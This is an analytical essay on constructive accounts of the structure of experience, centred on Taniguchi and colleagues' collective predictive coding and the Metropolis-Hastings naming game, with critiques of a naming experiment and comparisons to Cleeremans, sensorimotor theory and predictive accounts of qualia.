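# Constructive accounts of the structure of experience from learning and language

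## What the structure of experience is and what constructive accounts claim

Some experiences are more alike than others. Seeing red is more like seeing pink than like seeing blue, and orange looks like something between red and yellow. Philosophers use the word "qualia" for what experiences are like for the one who has them, such as what it is like to see green or to have a toothache. Many writers also assume, for instance, that qualia are private or that nobody can describe them. Taniguchi, Oizumi and colleagues (2024), in *Constructive Approach to Bidirectional Influence between Qualia Structure and Language Emergence*, use the word without either assumption, which is enough for asking how experiences relate to one another. The pattern of those relations, especially similarity, is called phenomenal structure.

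Constructive accounts hold that people form this pattern by learning from their senses, by communicating with one another, or by both. Taniguchi and colleagues argue for both. They propose that what people perceive shapes the language they arrive at, which then shapes how they organise what they perceive. They formalise this idea mathematically as collective predictive coding, the hypothesis that a community forms its language by jointly inferring signs that help its members predict what they perceive. According to *Symbol Emergence Systems Theory for Qualia Structure* (2023), an entry in KAKEN, Japan's database of research grants, Taniguchi leads a project on the subject that runs until 2028 and combines mathematical models, robots and experiments on people.

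The structure of experience needs explaining partly because it differs from physical order. Wavelengths of visible light run along a line from about 400 to 700 nanometres, but hues form a circle, because purple resembles both the blue at one end of the spectrum and the red at the other. Physically different mixtures of light can also look exactly the same.

To find the structure, then, researchers have to start from people's judgments. The philosopher Nelson Goodman saw that even judgments of whether two shades look the same can reveal an order. If shade x looks the same as y, and y the same as z, but x and z look different, then y belongs between them. Shepard (1962), in *The analysis of proximities*, made this sort of inference practical with a computer program that works out a position for every item using only which pairs of items are more alike than which other pairs. Psychologists rarely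 used such multidimensional scaling before Shepard's paper and a companion method of 1964, as Davison notes in *Introduction to Multidimensional Scaling and Its Applications*. Clark (1993) then built a philosophical theory of sensory qualities on the results. Its central notion, which Clark (2000) restates in *A Theory of Sentience*, is the quality space, an ordering of the qualities of one sense in which more similar qualities lie closer together. Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, traces the idea back to the philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and W. V. Quine and reports a recent surge of interest in it. Kleiner (2024), in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, sees early signs of a general change of method. Most theories of consciousness explain whether someone consciously perceives a stimulus, which is a yes-or-no matter. A structural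 theory also has to get the relations among experiences right, which is much harder to do by luck.

"Structure" is a wider term than "space". Distance in a space is normally the same in both directions, but similarity between experiences may not be. Closer to Truth's *Tsuchiya's Relational Approach to Qualia* summarises work in which the perceived similarity of red and pink can depend on which colour people see first. *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* (Lee-Youngzie, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes the structure of relations between experiences from the structure within a single experience, such as the layout of a scene. Constructive accounts mostly concern relations between experiences.

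### How a system can learn a structure

An internal representation is a pattern of activity, in a brain or an artificial network, that carries information about an input. Representation learning is the formation of such patterns from data. For example, a network can be trained to compress each photograph of a paint chip into two numbers and reconstruct the photograph from those numbers alone. Training adjusts the network's connections to improve the reconstruction, and the two numbers come to carry what distinguishes one chip from another, although no labels indicate which chips look alike. Taniguchi and colleagues cite a series of similar experiments in which robots collected visual, sound and touch data from objects and formed object categories from the data themselves.

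The two numbers are each paint chip's coordinates in the network's latent space, the space of all such points, where distance represents dissimilarity. Suppose, for illustration, that a red chip is at (0.9, 0.2), a pink one at (0.7, 0.3) and a blue one at (0.1, 0.8). Red is then about 0.22 from pink and exactly 1 from blue. A researcher can calculate these distances and see that they match the fact that red is more similar to pink than to blue. Real networks use hundreds or thousands of numbers instead of two.

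A space can also be built from words. Distributional semantics is the idea that a word's meaning can be recovered from the words that appear near it in texts. If "pink" and "red" both appear near "rose", "lipstick" and "blush", and "blue" mostly appears elsewhere, a program that has only counted neighbouring words will put "pink" closer to "red" than to "blue". Such programs can also capture relations between words. Word2vec, released in 2013, solves analogies by treating relations as steps in the space, so that the step from "man" to "king" also leads from "woman" to somewhere near "queen". Later researchers used the similar shapes of two languages' word spaces to translate words between them without any parallel texts.

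A learner could get a structure from its senses or from the language around it, and the interesting case is a learner with access to both. Taniguchi and colleagues report that in the robot studies, learning from words and sensory data together often produced different internal representations than learning from sensory data alone. Language could therefore affect perceptual representations in principle, but this finding does not show whether the representations formed with words are any closer to human ones.

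### Four separate claims

Talk of "constructing" experience can cover any of four claims:

1. People acquire phenomenal structure by learning.
2. Language helps to shape phenomenal structure.
3. Structure is all there is to the quality of an experience.
4. Building artificial systems is a good way to study how phenomenal structure forms.

Constructive accounts proper consist of the claims about learning and language. The claim that structure exhausts quality is a philosophical doctrine called structuralism about qualia. The claim about artificial systems recommends a method, called the constructive method. These claims often appear together, so a reader who rejects one may think she has refuted the others.

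Someone could think that infants form their colour space through months of looking, before they understand any words, and so accept a role for learning but none for language. She may also think that red has a quality beyond its relations to other colours, and that learning determines only the relations. She may well prefer to study the question by observing infants rather than by training neural networks.

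The claim about language is harder to separate from the claim about learning, since nobody is born knowing colour words. Still, one could hold that the basic structure is innate rather than learned, and that words only influence comparisons while a person is making them, much as a label on a bottle can influence a judgment about the wine. This view does not commit anyone to structuralism or to computer models.

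Structuralism does not depend on an account of learning. Loorits (2014), in *Structural qualia*, argues that qualia have internal structures that fully determine their quality, and identifies these structures with patterns in the brain. This argument would still hold if genes determined all of those patterns.

Whether structure exhausts quality is also a separate question from whether structural tools are useful, and Kleiner offers a precise way to distinguish them. Suppose there were only three colours, each equally unlike the other two. Swapping any two would preserve every relation, so you could not tell from the relations alone which colour is which. Mathematicians call a rearrangement that preserves all the relations an automorphism. On Kleiner's definition, structuralism about a domain of experience is true only if the domain has no automorphism except the one that leaves everything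 in place. Many mathematical spaces, including ordinary flat space, fail that test, but scientists still use them. The inverted spectrum puzzle, in which your red is my green and neither of us can tell, relies on a swap of this kind.

Someone who suspects that evolution fixed the colour space could use the constructive method to show it, for example by giving a network human-like receptors and no training on colour. Taniguchi and colleagues are not trying to build a conscious machine, and they treat a match between a network's structure and the human one as necessary, but not sufficient, for the network to have experiences like ours. They set aside the question of why there is experience at all, and they decline to say whether language or perception contributes more. Of their four claims, they offer the two about learning and language as hypotheses and the one about method as a recommendation.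 Even a decisive argument against structuralism would therefore leave most of their programme intact.

They favour the method because it gives researchers more control. A researcher can train the same network with and without words and compare the results, which nobody can do with a child. They overstate the contrast when they write that psychological experiments can find only correlations, since an experimenter can find a cause by randomly assigning people to learn new colour terms. But no experimenter can assign someone to a life without language, which is the comparison most needed to test the hypothesis. The method's weak point is that if a network trained in a certain way ends up with a human-like structure, this shows only that humans *could* have got theirs in that way. Other kinds of training, or none, might give the same result, and one successful model cannot rule them out.

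### The assumption that links models to experience

Nobody observes experience in a network, or directly in another person. Taniguchi and colleagues therefore adopt the working assumption that the structure of internal representations tracks the structure of experience, so that a change in the representations can indicate a change in experience. Any conclusion about experience drawn from simulations depends on this assumption.

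Clark gives some support for the assumption with an argument from information. If a person can reliably tell two shades apart, the difference must survive at every stage between the eye and the answer, because later stages cannot recover it once it is lost. Sensory states must therefore have at least as much structure as the person's discriminations. They may have more, but the argument does not show which part of the extra structure, if any, the person experiences.

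Some evidence from the brain supports the same conclusion. Kob (2023), in *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness*, describes a study of how the visual cortex responds to eight colours of equal brightness and saturation. In the area V4, the patterns of activity formed a ring like the colour wheel. In V1, an earlier stage of visual processing, the researchers could also tell from the activity which colour a person was looking at, but the patterns did not follow the order in which people experience hues. Kob takes this as a reason to count V4, but not V1, as a candidate for the neural basis of colour experience. This is a sensible use of the assumption that experience follows neural structure, but a poor test of it, because a researcher who picks the area that matches cannot then cite the match as proof.

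Those who rely on the assumption doubt that the mapping is simple. Taniguchi and colleagues call the relation "highly complex" and cite patients who recover abilities after brain damage although the damaged tissue does not come back, and others who lose part of their sight without noticing. Large changes in the brain do not always bring straightforward changes in experience. This may be due to plasticity, the brain's capacity to reorganise, and degeneracy, which means that differently built neural systems can do the same job. In simulations, a network trained with words may therefore differ measurably from one trained without them, but the difference may be of a kind that would not change anyone's experience.

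Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, add a requirement beyond correspondence. On their view, a neural structure counts only if later processing uses it and it influences behaviour in a way that preserves the structure. They illustrate this with the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill, though nothing uses the likeness. The same requirement makes sense for artificial networks. We learn little from a layer whose distances agree with human similarity judgments if the rest of the network does not use those distances. Paßler and Doerig also point out that the human data in the comparison are reports and choices, which stand in for experience, so a model that matches "human phenomenal structure" has in practice matched what people say and do.

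Kleiner is even more sceptical, arguing that a structure-preserving mapping connects two structures that are already known, but does not explain why either has the shape it has or how one would look if things had been different. The constructive method does rather better on this last point than a search for matching brain areas, since changing the training shows how a network's structure would have differed. Applying that result to experience, however, still requires the assumption.

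Constructive accounts have four main rivals. The oldest explains the structure of experience by fixed sensory physiology. In 1801 Thomas Young inferred that the eye has three kinds of colour receptor from the fact that three adjustable lights can match any other, and his inference does not depend on learning or language. The second rival keeps learning but drops language, so that colour words merely label a structure people have already learned by looking. The third is integrated information theory, which *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (2026) applies to the experience of space, time and objects. The theory holds that an experience is identical with the cause-effect structure of its physical substrate, so learning can matter only through the wiring it leaves behind. Finally, *Qualia & Natural Selection* (2025) assumes that nobody can derive qualities from structure alone. If so, a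 complete account of how people come to place red near pink would still leave out what red is like.

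## Collective predictive coding and the shared shaping of language and experience

Taniguchi, Oizumi, Saji, Horii and Tsuchiya have developed the most explicit account linking phenomenal structure to the emergence of language. The title of their 2024 paper referred to a constructive approach to "bidirectional causation" between the two. They changed "causation" to "influence" in the 2025 revision.

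The new word, "influence", weakens the claim. Language causes a difference in experience only if the experience would have been different under another language, with everything else the same. The paper does not demonstrate this in people. It relies on simulations and on psychological experiments whose results, by its own account, have not converged. "Influence" still implies dependence in both directions, but it leaves open how much of that dependence is causal in people.

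The account rests on collective predictive coding. Predictive coding is the theory that a brain constantly predicts its sensory input and revises its internal representations when those predictions are wrong. Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models*, suggested that a community does the same with its language. They write that if two people's brains were wired together, a shared word would be an internal state of the combined brain, inferred from both people's perceptions. Brains aren't connected this way, so people have to get the same result by talking. Taniguchi (2024), in *Collective predictive coding hypothesis*, developed the suggestion into a theory of how forming representations and sharing meanings depend on each other.

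In *Atom as an Agent*, Hashimoto and Taniguchi (2026) give the example of several people looking at one apple from different angles, so that each gets a different picture. They settle on the word "apple", and each then uses it to predict their own view. *Collective predictive coding as model of science* says that if the collective predictive coding hypothesis is right, human language encodes information about the world that many people have gathered through their senses. The paper models science in the same way, with peer review as part of the communication between scientists.

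### The two equations

For a group of people looking at the same thing, the model is

p(w, all z, all o) = p(w) × ∏ₖ p(oᵏ | zᵏ) p(zᵏ | w)

Here w is the shared language, in the simplest case one word for the thing in view. Person k has an internal representation zᵏ and receives the sensory observation oᵏ. The probability of the word before anyone looks is p(w). The term p(zᵏ | w) describes which representations person k expects given the word, and p(oᵏ | zᵏ) describes which observations they expect given the representation. The symbol ∏ₖ means that the last two terms are multiplied across everyone in the group.

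Statisticians call this a generative model because it works as a recipe: draw a word, then a representation for each person, then what each person senses. Words obviously do not bring apples into being. The recipe describes predictions, and perception has to run it backwards, from sensations to a word that would account for them. The matching inference model is

q(w, all z | all o) = q(w | all z) × ∏ₖ q(zᵏ | oᵏ)

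The letter q marks an approximation, used because the exact calculation is usually too laborious. Each person infers a representation from their own senses, and the group infers the word from everyone's representations. Learning adjusts both models until the approximation is close and the predictions fit what people observe. This is standard latent-variable modelling, which explains data by quantities that nobody observes directly, as Hashimoto and Taniguchi acknowledge about their own version. Collective predictive coding is distinctive in dividing the model among agents who cannot observe one another's internal representations.

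Downward constraint, the influence of a shared language on individuals' representations, is the term p(zᵏ | w). Suppose, for illustration, that one number represents a tile's color, with a typical blue at 0 and a typical green at 1. If the spread around each word's typical value and the sensory noise both have a variance of 1, the best estimate lies halfway between the sensed value and the word's typical value. A tile sensed as 0.4 is then represented as 0.2 by someone who thinks of it as blue. A tile sensed as 0.6 is represented as 0.3 under "blue" and 0.8 under "green". The sensed values are 0.2 apart, but the representations are 0.1 apart if both tiles are called blue and 0.6 apart if the first is called blue and the second green. If experience follows internal representations, as the authors assume, then the words have changed how alike the tiles look.

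The term q(w | all z) represents upward organization, the influence of those representations on the language. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a word given everyone's representations is proportional to p(w) multiplied by p(zᵏ | w) for each person. A word that fits one person's representation very badly therefore becomes less probable, even if it fits everyone else's.

The term q(zᵏ | oᵏ) in the inference equation does not include w. This means that a person looking at something forms a representation from the senses alone. Language has its effect earlier, during training, which pulls the representation towards what the word predicts. In the naming game described below, by contrast, the current word directly affects the listener's representation. Experiments could distinguish these two accounts by having people repeat nonsense syllables during a colour task, which prevents them from silently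 naming the colours. The usual effect of their language should shrink if the current word matters, but not if language works only through training.

The equations also cannot establish causation. One can rewrite the joint distribution to start from the representations and end with the word without changing any probability. An arrow from w to z in a diagram of the model is therefore a choice about how to do the calculation, so "influence" is the safer title.

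More seriously, the model has no separate term for the apple. Once w is given, the model treats people's representations as independent of one another, so anything they have in common must come through w. But two infants who know no words will also form similar representations of an apple, because they are looking at the same apple. In the model, w has to stand for both the word and the apple. A good fit to the data therefore would not show whether people's representations agree because they share a language or because they share a world. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis gives the second explanation for similar agreement among neural networks.

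### How the naming game works

The equations do not explain how a group could infer w when nobody has access to more than one of the representations. The Metropolis-Hastings naming game is the proposed explanation. Hagiwara, Taniguchi and others introduced it for one particular model, and Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues later generalized it. Here, the players are Anna and Ben.

1. Anna and Ben look at the same object, and each forms a representation of it, zᴬ and zᴮ.
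2. Anna names the object. She draws a word at random according to its probability given her representation, so if she finds "green" 60% likely, she says "green" six times in ten.
3. Ben already has a name w for the object. He compares how well his representation fits Anna's word w′ with how well it fits his own, and adopts hers with probability min(1, P(zᴮ | w′) / P(zᴮ | w)). Otherwise he keeps his own.
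4. After they have gone through all the objects, Ben updates what he expects from each word and his representations of the objects. Then they swap roles.

Nobody tells Ben whether he chose correctly. Many earlier simulations used referential games, in which the listener tries to pick the object the speaker means and both players learn from whether the pick was right. Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues argue, following the psychologist Michael Tomasello, that children rarely learn words from such explicit feedback. They replace it with joint attention, in which both players know they are looking at the same thing. Infants can do this early, and learn much of their language through it.

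The two kinds of game also differ in what counts as success, according to *Recursive Metropolis-Hastings naming game*, which deals with groups of agents. In a referential game, signs are good if they let the listener find the right object, whereas under collective predictive coding they are good if they form a good joint representation of the world, even when no one has to find an object.

### Where the listener's rule comes from

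Metropolis-Hastings is a standard method of sampling from a probability distribution P that is hard to sample directly. It takes proposals from an easier distribution Q and accepts only some of them. When the proposals do not depend on the current value w, the probability of moving to a proposed value w′ is

min(1, [P(w′) Q(w)] / [P(w) Q(w′)])

Over many rounds, each value then turns up as often as P requires.

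In the naming game, the distribution to sample is P(w | zᴬ, zᴮ), the probability of each word given both representations. It is hard to sample because neither player knows both. Anna's proposals come from P(w | zᴬ), which she can work out alone. In the model, Ben's representation depends on Anna's only through the word, so Bayes' theorem gives

P(w | zᴬ, zᴮ) = P(zᴮ | w) P(w | zᴬ) / P(zᴮ | zᴬ)

Putting this into the acceptance ratio for both words gives

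[P(zᴮ | w′) P(w′ | zᴬ) P(w | zᴬ)] / [P(zᴮ | w) P(w | zᴬ) P(w′ | zᴬ)]

The factor P(zᴮ | zᴬ) has already dropped out because it does not depend on the word. Each of Anna's terms now appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel too. This leaves P(zᴮ | w′) / P(zᴮ | w), which involves only Ben's representation and his expectations about the words, so he can apply the correct rule without knowing anything about Anna's internal state.

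Ben represents one tile as 0.2. His current word for it is "blue", with a mean of 0, and Anna says "green", with a mean of 1. Both words have a variance of 1. The tile is 0.8 from the mean of "green" and 0.2 from the mean of "blue". For this bell-shaped distribution, the likelihood ratio is exp(−0.8²/2 + 0.2²/2), or exp(−0.3), so Ben accepts "green" with a probability of about 0.74. The probability is this high, even though "green" fits worse, because the two distributions overlap a great deal. With a variance of 0.1, the ratio would be exp(−3), and he would accept about one time in twenty.

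To check the rule, suppose that Anna represents the tile as 0.9, uses the words as Ben does, and has no prior preference between the two words. On her own she would give "green" a probability of about 60%. Someone who knew both representations would give it 52.5%. In the game, Ben moves from "blue" to "green" with a probability of 0.6 × 0.74, about 0.44, and from "green" to "blue" with a probability of 0.4 × 1, since he always accepts the word that fits better. In the long run he therefore calls the tile green about 52.5% of the time, as he would if the two had pooled their perceptions.

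If Ben accepted every word, he would say "green" 60% of the time and his own perception would count for nothing.

The derivation requires joint attention and honest sampling. If Ben is looking at a different tile, no single word belongs to both representations and the game mixes up two objects. Anna samples honestly if she proposes each word with the probability she assigns to it, and her terms cancel only under this condition. If she always says the word she thinks most likely, Ben will sooner or later accept "green" and never hear another word, so he ends up at 100% "green" instead of 52.5%. People who simplify, persuade or show off do not sample honestly in this sense.

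Finally, the representations and word meanings must stay fixed during naming. In the full game they change between rounds, as each player learns from its own list of current names. The two lists can differ, although the joint model has only one name per object, and Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues call the overall procedure approximate. They also show that the mathematics works without turn-taking, even if one player does all the talking, which is rather unlike conversation.

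Successful naming does not show that the players have the same experiences. Suppose Ben's spectrum were inverted, with blue at 1 and green at 0 on his scale. He would learn his word meanings accordingly, every ratio would be the same, and he and Anna would agree just as often. Successful naming also leaves much of phenomenal structure undetermined, since two players can sort tiles into the same five groups while disagreeing about which groups are most alike.

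A bigger gap is that the game produces only labels. Taniguchi, Oizumi and colleagues expect language to shape experience largely through distributional semantics, which requires words that occur together, but the players utter only one name at a time. They see the step from simple naming to richer language as a central challenge for their programme. So far they have a proof only for single names, and the part of the programme most relevant to the structure of experience is still a conjecture.

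The proof also does not depend on the players being able to have experiences. Hashimoto and Taniguchi had the atoms in a simulated magnet play a generalised version of the game. Each atom has a spin that points up or down. It proposes a value for a shared variable based on its own spin, and its neighbours assess the proposal. Starting from random settings, the atoms learned a common magnetic pattern. The result shows how general the method is, but it also means that evidence about human language has to come from human behaviour.

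### Do people accept names in this way?

Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in joint-attention naming game*, looked for such evidence. They paired up 20 people, aged 21 to 59, and put the two members of each pair in separate rooms with laptops. Both members saw the same 15 coloured circles, in random order. The colours came from three overlapping clusters in a colour space designed so that distances match perceived differences. The pairs played with two sets of circles, one easy to sort and one hard.

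Each person first sorted the circles into categories labelled A to E. One partner then named a circle with one of those letters, and the other pressed a button to accept or reject the name and could revise their own sorting. The partners swapped roles and went through the circles three times. Everyone made 45 decisions per set, which comes to 1,800 in all.

The researchers could not observe anyone's internal representation, so they estimated it by fitting a statistical model to the colours, the names and each person's sorting. They used the model to calculate r, the probability that the Metropolis-Hastings rule would accept each name. Then they fitted a straight line, a × r + b, to the chance that a person accepts a name. The slope a is 1 and the baseline b is 0 for someone who follows the rule exactly, while a is 0 for someone who ignores it.

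Across both sets and all participants, a was 0.51 and b was 0.48. People accepted more than 99% of the names that the rule would certainly accept, and nearly half of those it would almost certainly reject. The researchers also ran a thousand simulations in which people's decisions did not depend on r, and the real slope was too large to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

They then compared the rule with four others:

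- accept at the person's own average rate, whatever the name;
- consider only how well the new name fits, without comparing it to the old one;
- use the difference between the two fits instead of their ratio;
- accept 90% of the time if r is above 0.5, and 10% of the time otherwise.

Overall, the Metropolis-Hastings rule matched people's decisions better than any of the alternatives did. But for six of the twenty people, it did not do significantly better than a constant acceptance rate.

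The data support a weaker claim than Okumura and colleagues' conclusion that people name things by decentralised Bayesian inference. When the speaker happens to use the listener's own current name, the two fits are identical, so r is exactly 1 and the rule requires the listener to accept. Almost any theory would predict acceptance in that case, yet the analysis pools these trials with the rest. A listener who accepts her own current name for the object and accepts any other half the time, at random, could produce much the same line, with a baseline near a half and near-certain acceptance at the top, and none of the four competing rules behaves this way.

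The experiment is also weak evidence on whether people's acceptance is graded, as the rule requires, because r was rarely between 0.2 and 0.8, and outside that range a graded rule is hard to distinguish from a yes-or-no rule. The comparison also put both alternative rules at a disadvantage. The yes-or-no rule rejected one in ten of the names that people almost always accept, and the constant rule was scored on decisions it made at random. If a person accepts three names out of four, a rule that accepts at random three times in four will match 62.5% of that person's decisions, while one that always accepts will match 75%.

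Individual differences were large. Two people followed the rule almost perfectly on the easy set, but nine of the twenty accepted everything or nearly everything on one set or the other, so their slopes were about zero. The paper still reports p-values below 0.001 for most of these cases, which makes no sense for a test of whether the slope is above zero. I would therefore put little weight on the individual significance tests.

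Accepting everything may have been politeness, or a sensible way to finish a task in which nothing depends on the names. In simulations, agents that accept everything end up agreeing less on names.

The experiment tested only one of the conditions for collective inference. It did not check whether speakers sampled their words honestly, or whether people learned from the exchange as the model requires. It also did not test downward constraint, which would have required participants to judge how similar the circles looked before and after they agreed on names. These judgments would be easy to add and, I think, would make the experiment more interesting.

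### Which experiences language should affect most

Taniguchi, Oizumi and colleagues expect language to affect some kinds of experience more than others. They adapt a scheme from Haun and Tononi that divides visual experience into three levels. The base level is the visual field, with its regions and locations, such as the arrangement of dots on a screen. The intermediate level groups features into colours, edges, textures and simple surfaces, as in the colour gradient of a sunset. At the high level, people recognise objects and scenes, such as a bird flying in a blue sky.

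On this account, language should matter least at the base level, which may simply reflect the structure of the sensory input. It should have some effect at the intermediate level, because grouping features involves categories. Its effect should be largest at the high level, where what people recognise is more abstract, often depends on their culture, and does not come directly from raw sensation.

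The tile example suggests a reason for this ordering. When the sensory noise was as large as the spread of the words, switching from "blue" to "green" moved the tile's representation by 0.5, from 0.2 to 0.7. If the variance of the noise falls to 0.1, the same switch moves it by only 0.09, from about 0.36 to 0.45. A word therefore changes a percept much more when the sensory evidence is ambiguous than when it is clear. Dots on a screen are usually clear, whereas a smile could be friendly or mocking. This explanation goes beyond the published equations, which give each person a single representation with no levels.

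Colour, the standard example in this field, belongs to the intermediate level, where the authors predict only that language "might" have an effect "to some extent". Their account would therefore fit a study that finds a small effect of colour words as well as one that finds hardly any. The high level offers a better test, but effects there are harder to interpret. If speakers of two languages judge the similarity of smiles differently, they may see the smiles differently, or they may see them alike and apply different concepts. Philosophers disagree about whether concepts in themselves affect what an experience is like, and the authors leave that debate aside.

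Abstract concepts such as "democratic country" are above all three levels, and people can build them only by explaining them in sentences. The authors suggest that language's effects on these concepts could spread down to perception. They also hope to extend the account to emotions, which others have already argued people experience partly by constructing them from words.

### What would count against the hypothesis

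The authors are not trying to explain why there is any experience at all, which the philosopher David Chalmers called the hard problem, or to build a conscious machine, so failing at either would not refute them. Evidence could support or undermine their hypothesis about language and the structure of experience, but its two directions need different tests.

The case for upward organization would be much weaker if people accepted names regardless of how well the names fit their perceptions. A fair test would exclude trials in which both partners already use the same name and include enough borderline colours to produce intermediate values of r. It would also give the partners different views of each object, since pooling perceptions is pointless when both people see the same thing. If pairs then sorted the objects no better than individuals working alone, the claim that they were pooling what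 they saw would lose its main support.

The simplest test of downward constraint is to randomly assign people to learn new names for the same colours and see whether their similarity judgments change. The control group should sort the colours equally often without names, because practice alone might change how the colours look. If the change disappeared when people could not silently use the names, that would suggest that the names affected the judgment rather than any lasting representation. If careful experiments at every level found no change, the downward half of the hypothesis would be false or too weak to matter.

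Comparing communities could also provide evidence against the idea that language helps to align people's experience. If the idea is right, two people who share a language should have more similar phenomenal structures than two people who have had much the same sensory experience but speak languages that divide it up differently. Equal similarity in both cases would suggest that the agreement comes from the shared world or from shared biology.

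These tests are all limited because the account leaves open how strong the influence is in either direction. An effect may be too small for an experiment to detect, so a null result only sets an upper limit. The ordering of the levels is easier to refute. According to the account, language should affect the recognition of objects more than the grouping of colours, and the grouping of colours more than the layout of the visual field. An experiment that used equally sensitive measures at each level and found the reverse would contradict the account, however small the effects.

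## Other accounts on which experience is learned

Collective predictive coding assumes that people have experiences and tries to explain how those experiences come to be related. Other theorists use learning to explain other things, such as why a brain state is conscious, why seeing feels different from hearing, or why people find experience so mysterious. Some of them hardly rely on language, but the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who uses learning to explain emotions, relies on it at least as much as Taniguchi and his colleagues do.

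### Learning to be conscious

The psychologist Axel Cleeremans (2011) argues that a system needs both self-knowledge and preferences to have any experience, and that it can get them only by learning. A thermostat responds to temperature, but it has no information about its own states, and no temperature matters to it more than another. According to Cleeremans's "radical plasticity thesis", a system has conscious experience if and only if it has learned about its own representations in a way that gives them value for it. On this view, brain activity is unconscious at first, and the brain learns to be conscious.

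Cleeremans illustrates the need for self-knowledge with a network that Geoffrey Hinton trained in 1986 on the family trees of an Italian and an English family. Given "Maria" and "wife", for instance, the correct output was "Roberto". Nothing in the input indicated nationality, but some of the network's internal units came to respond to it. Cleeremans calls the network sensitive to nationality but not aware of it, because it has no representation of its own sensitivity. A second network would have to take the first one's internal states as input to form such a representation.

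A second network could also tell perception from hallucination. A network that recognises digits will output "9" when it receives an image of a 9, but also when someone activates the matching internal pattern directly. If the second network had learned which images normally go with which patterns, it could detect that the image was missing.

Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali built a small system along these lines. One network learned to identify the digits 0 to 9. A second network received the first network's internal activity and had to place a high wager when the first was right and a low wager when it was wrong. At the start, the digit network was nearly always wrong, so the wagering network did well by betting low every time. Its success fell to chance about 40 rounds into training, although the digit network was by then well above chance. After that, both improved. Cleeremans interprets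 this as a shift from unconscious to conscious processing.

The curve is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks, because a wagering network could produce the same fall and rise by ignoring the individual digits and always betting on whichever outcome had recently been more common. It would be right 90% of the time when the digit network scores 10%, half the time when the digit network scores 50%, and always when the digit network scores 100%. Wagers that separated right answers from wrong ones while overall accuracy stayed the same would be better evidence. Later models by Pasquali and colleagues reproduced how people's wagers relate to their performance in three tasks, including one on blindsight, in which people with brain damage respond correctly to things they say they cannot see.

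Language plays almost no part in this account. Cleeremans describes the brain's theory of itself as "emphatically non-conceptual", although he says the brain also learns from other people. He thinks the brain learns how similar its representation of each stimulus is to its representations of others, that the stimulus comes to evoke this knowledge, and that the knowledge gives the experience its quality. Red would then look more like pink than like blue because the brain has learned how its own responses to the three compare. Two people whose visual systems respond identically could still differ in how alike the colours look to them, if they had learned different things about those responses.

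Cleeremans asks why, if a representation is not conscious in itself, adding another representation of it would help. He replies that the added representation gives the agent information about its own states, and that it produces consciousness only if the agent has learned it by itself and cares what happens to it. This explains how a system could report, doubt and correct its states, but not why any of this should feel like something. Cleeremans finds it hard to see what a feeling could be beyond a state's emotional value and its learned associations. He admits that one can imagine an agent that has both and feels nothing but, without much argument, dismisses such an agent as a mere simulation. His thesis is therefore more convincing as a proposal about which states are conscious than as an explanation of why there is consciousness. The wagering system is not conscious by his own criteria,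 since its designers chose the task and nothing matters to it.

### Quality as know-how

In the sensorimotor account that the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë proposed in 2001, people learn how their movements change what they sense. According to the summary in *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025), the quality of a perception lies in the skilful mastery of these regularities. If you shut your eyes, you stop seeing the room but still hear the radio. If you walk towards the radio, it looks bigger and sounds louder. Someone who has mastered such regularities knows, without thinking about it, what seeing is like as opposed to hearing.

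People learn these regularities by moving and sensing, without needing words. Cleeremans describes his thesis as much the same idea turned inwards, because on his account the brain also learns how activity in one of its regions affects the others.

The account offers an explanation of phenomenal structure, because experiences should be similar to the extent that the regularities behind them are. It explains the difference between the senses well, but similarities among colours are harder to explain. To explain why red is closer to pink than to blue, one would have to show that, as the eye or the surface moves, light from a red surface changes more like light from a pink surface than like light from a blue one. A researcher could at least measure this without asking anyone about their experience.

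Critics such as the philosopher Ned Block object that movement may cause experiences without being part of them. People see vividly in dreams while they lie still, and someone who is paralysed does not go blind. Defenders reply that the account requires mastery of how movement changes experience, rather than movement itself, and that a paralysed person still knows how the view would change if she turned her head.

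The reply works, but it makes the account less distinctive. If the know-how is enough, then the experience depends on expectations stored in the brain, and the moving body matters because people normally acquire those expectations by moving. A person born with the right expectations should then have the same experiences without practice. Learning would explain how people come to have an experience of a certain quality, but the quality would not depend on how they acquired the know-how.

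### Why experience seems mysterious

A theory can also use learning to explain people's beliefs about experience. Chalmers, who named the hard problem, calls this the meta-problem of consciousness: why do people think there is a hard problem, and say that red has a quality no physical account could capture? Clark, Friston and Wilkinson (2019), in *Bayesing Qualia*, answer that the brain infers qualia in the way it infers everything else. (This is Andy Clark, not the Clark who wrote about quality spaces.)

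Clark and colleagues treat the brain as a hierarchy of inferences, with raw stimulation at the bottom, states such as redness or pain in the middle, and hypotheses about the outside world at the top. Evolution made the brain very certain of the middle states, because an animal that hesitates over whether a predator's beak is red is unlikely to survive long. But these states leave their causes uncertain. A clear liquid spouting into the air could be a water fountain, a vodka fountain or part of a dream. Creatures with sufficiently rich models can hold the appearance fixed while they consider such explanations, and so notice that they are sure how things look even when they are unsure how things are. Clark and colleagues think that this leads such creatures to represent the middle states as irreducibly special, and then to be puzzled by them.

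On this account, qualia exist as variables in the brain's model, not as raw data given to it. The brain arrives at them from sensory input, under evolutionary pressure and without language. The proposal is about why red seems special and offers little explanation of why red is close to pink, though the middle states could still have a structure that someone else could explain.

Fernando and his co-authors at Google DeepMind think this leaves out why people talk about qualia. Humans badly want others to understand them, so they invent words, mime and art to make their inner states public. Apes trained to use symbols mostly use them to get things and do not coin terms for new feelings. Fernando and colleagues also cite the neurologist Oliver Sacks's account of Joseph, a deaf boy who started school at eleven without any language. He could draw and play tic-tac-toe but could not grasp the idea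 of a question, and he seemed to Sacks to yearn for language. The group argues that nobody could form the concept of qualia without shared words or signs.

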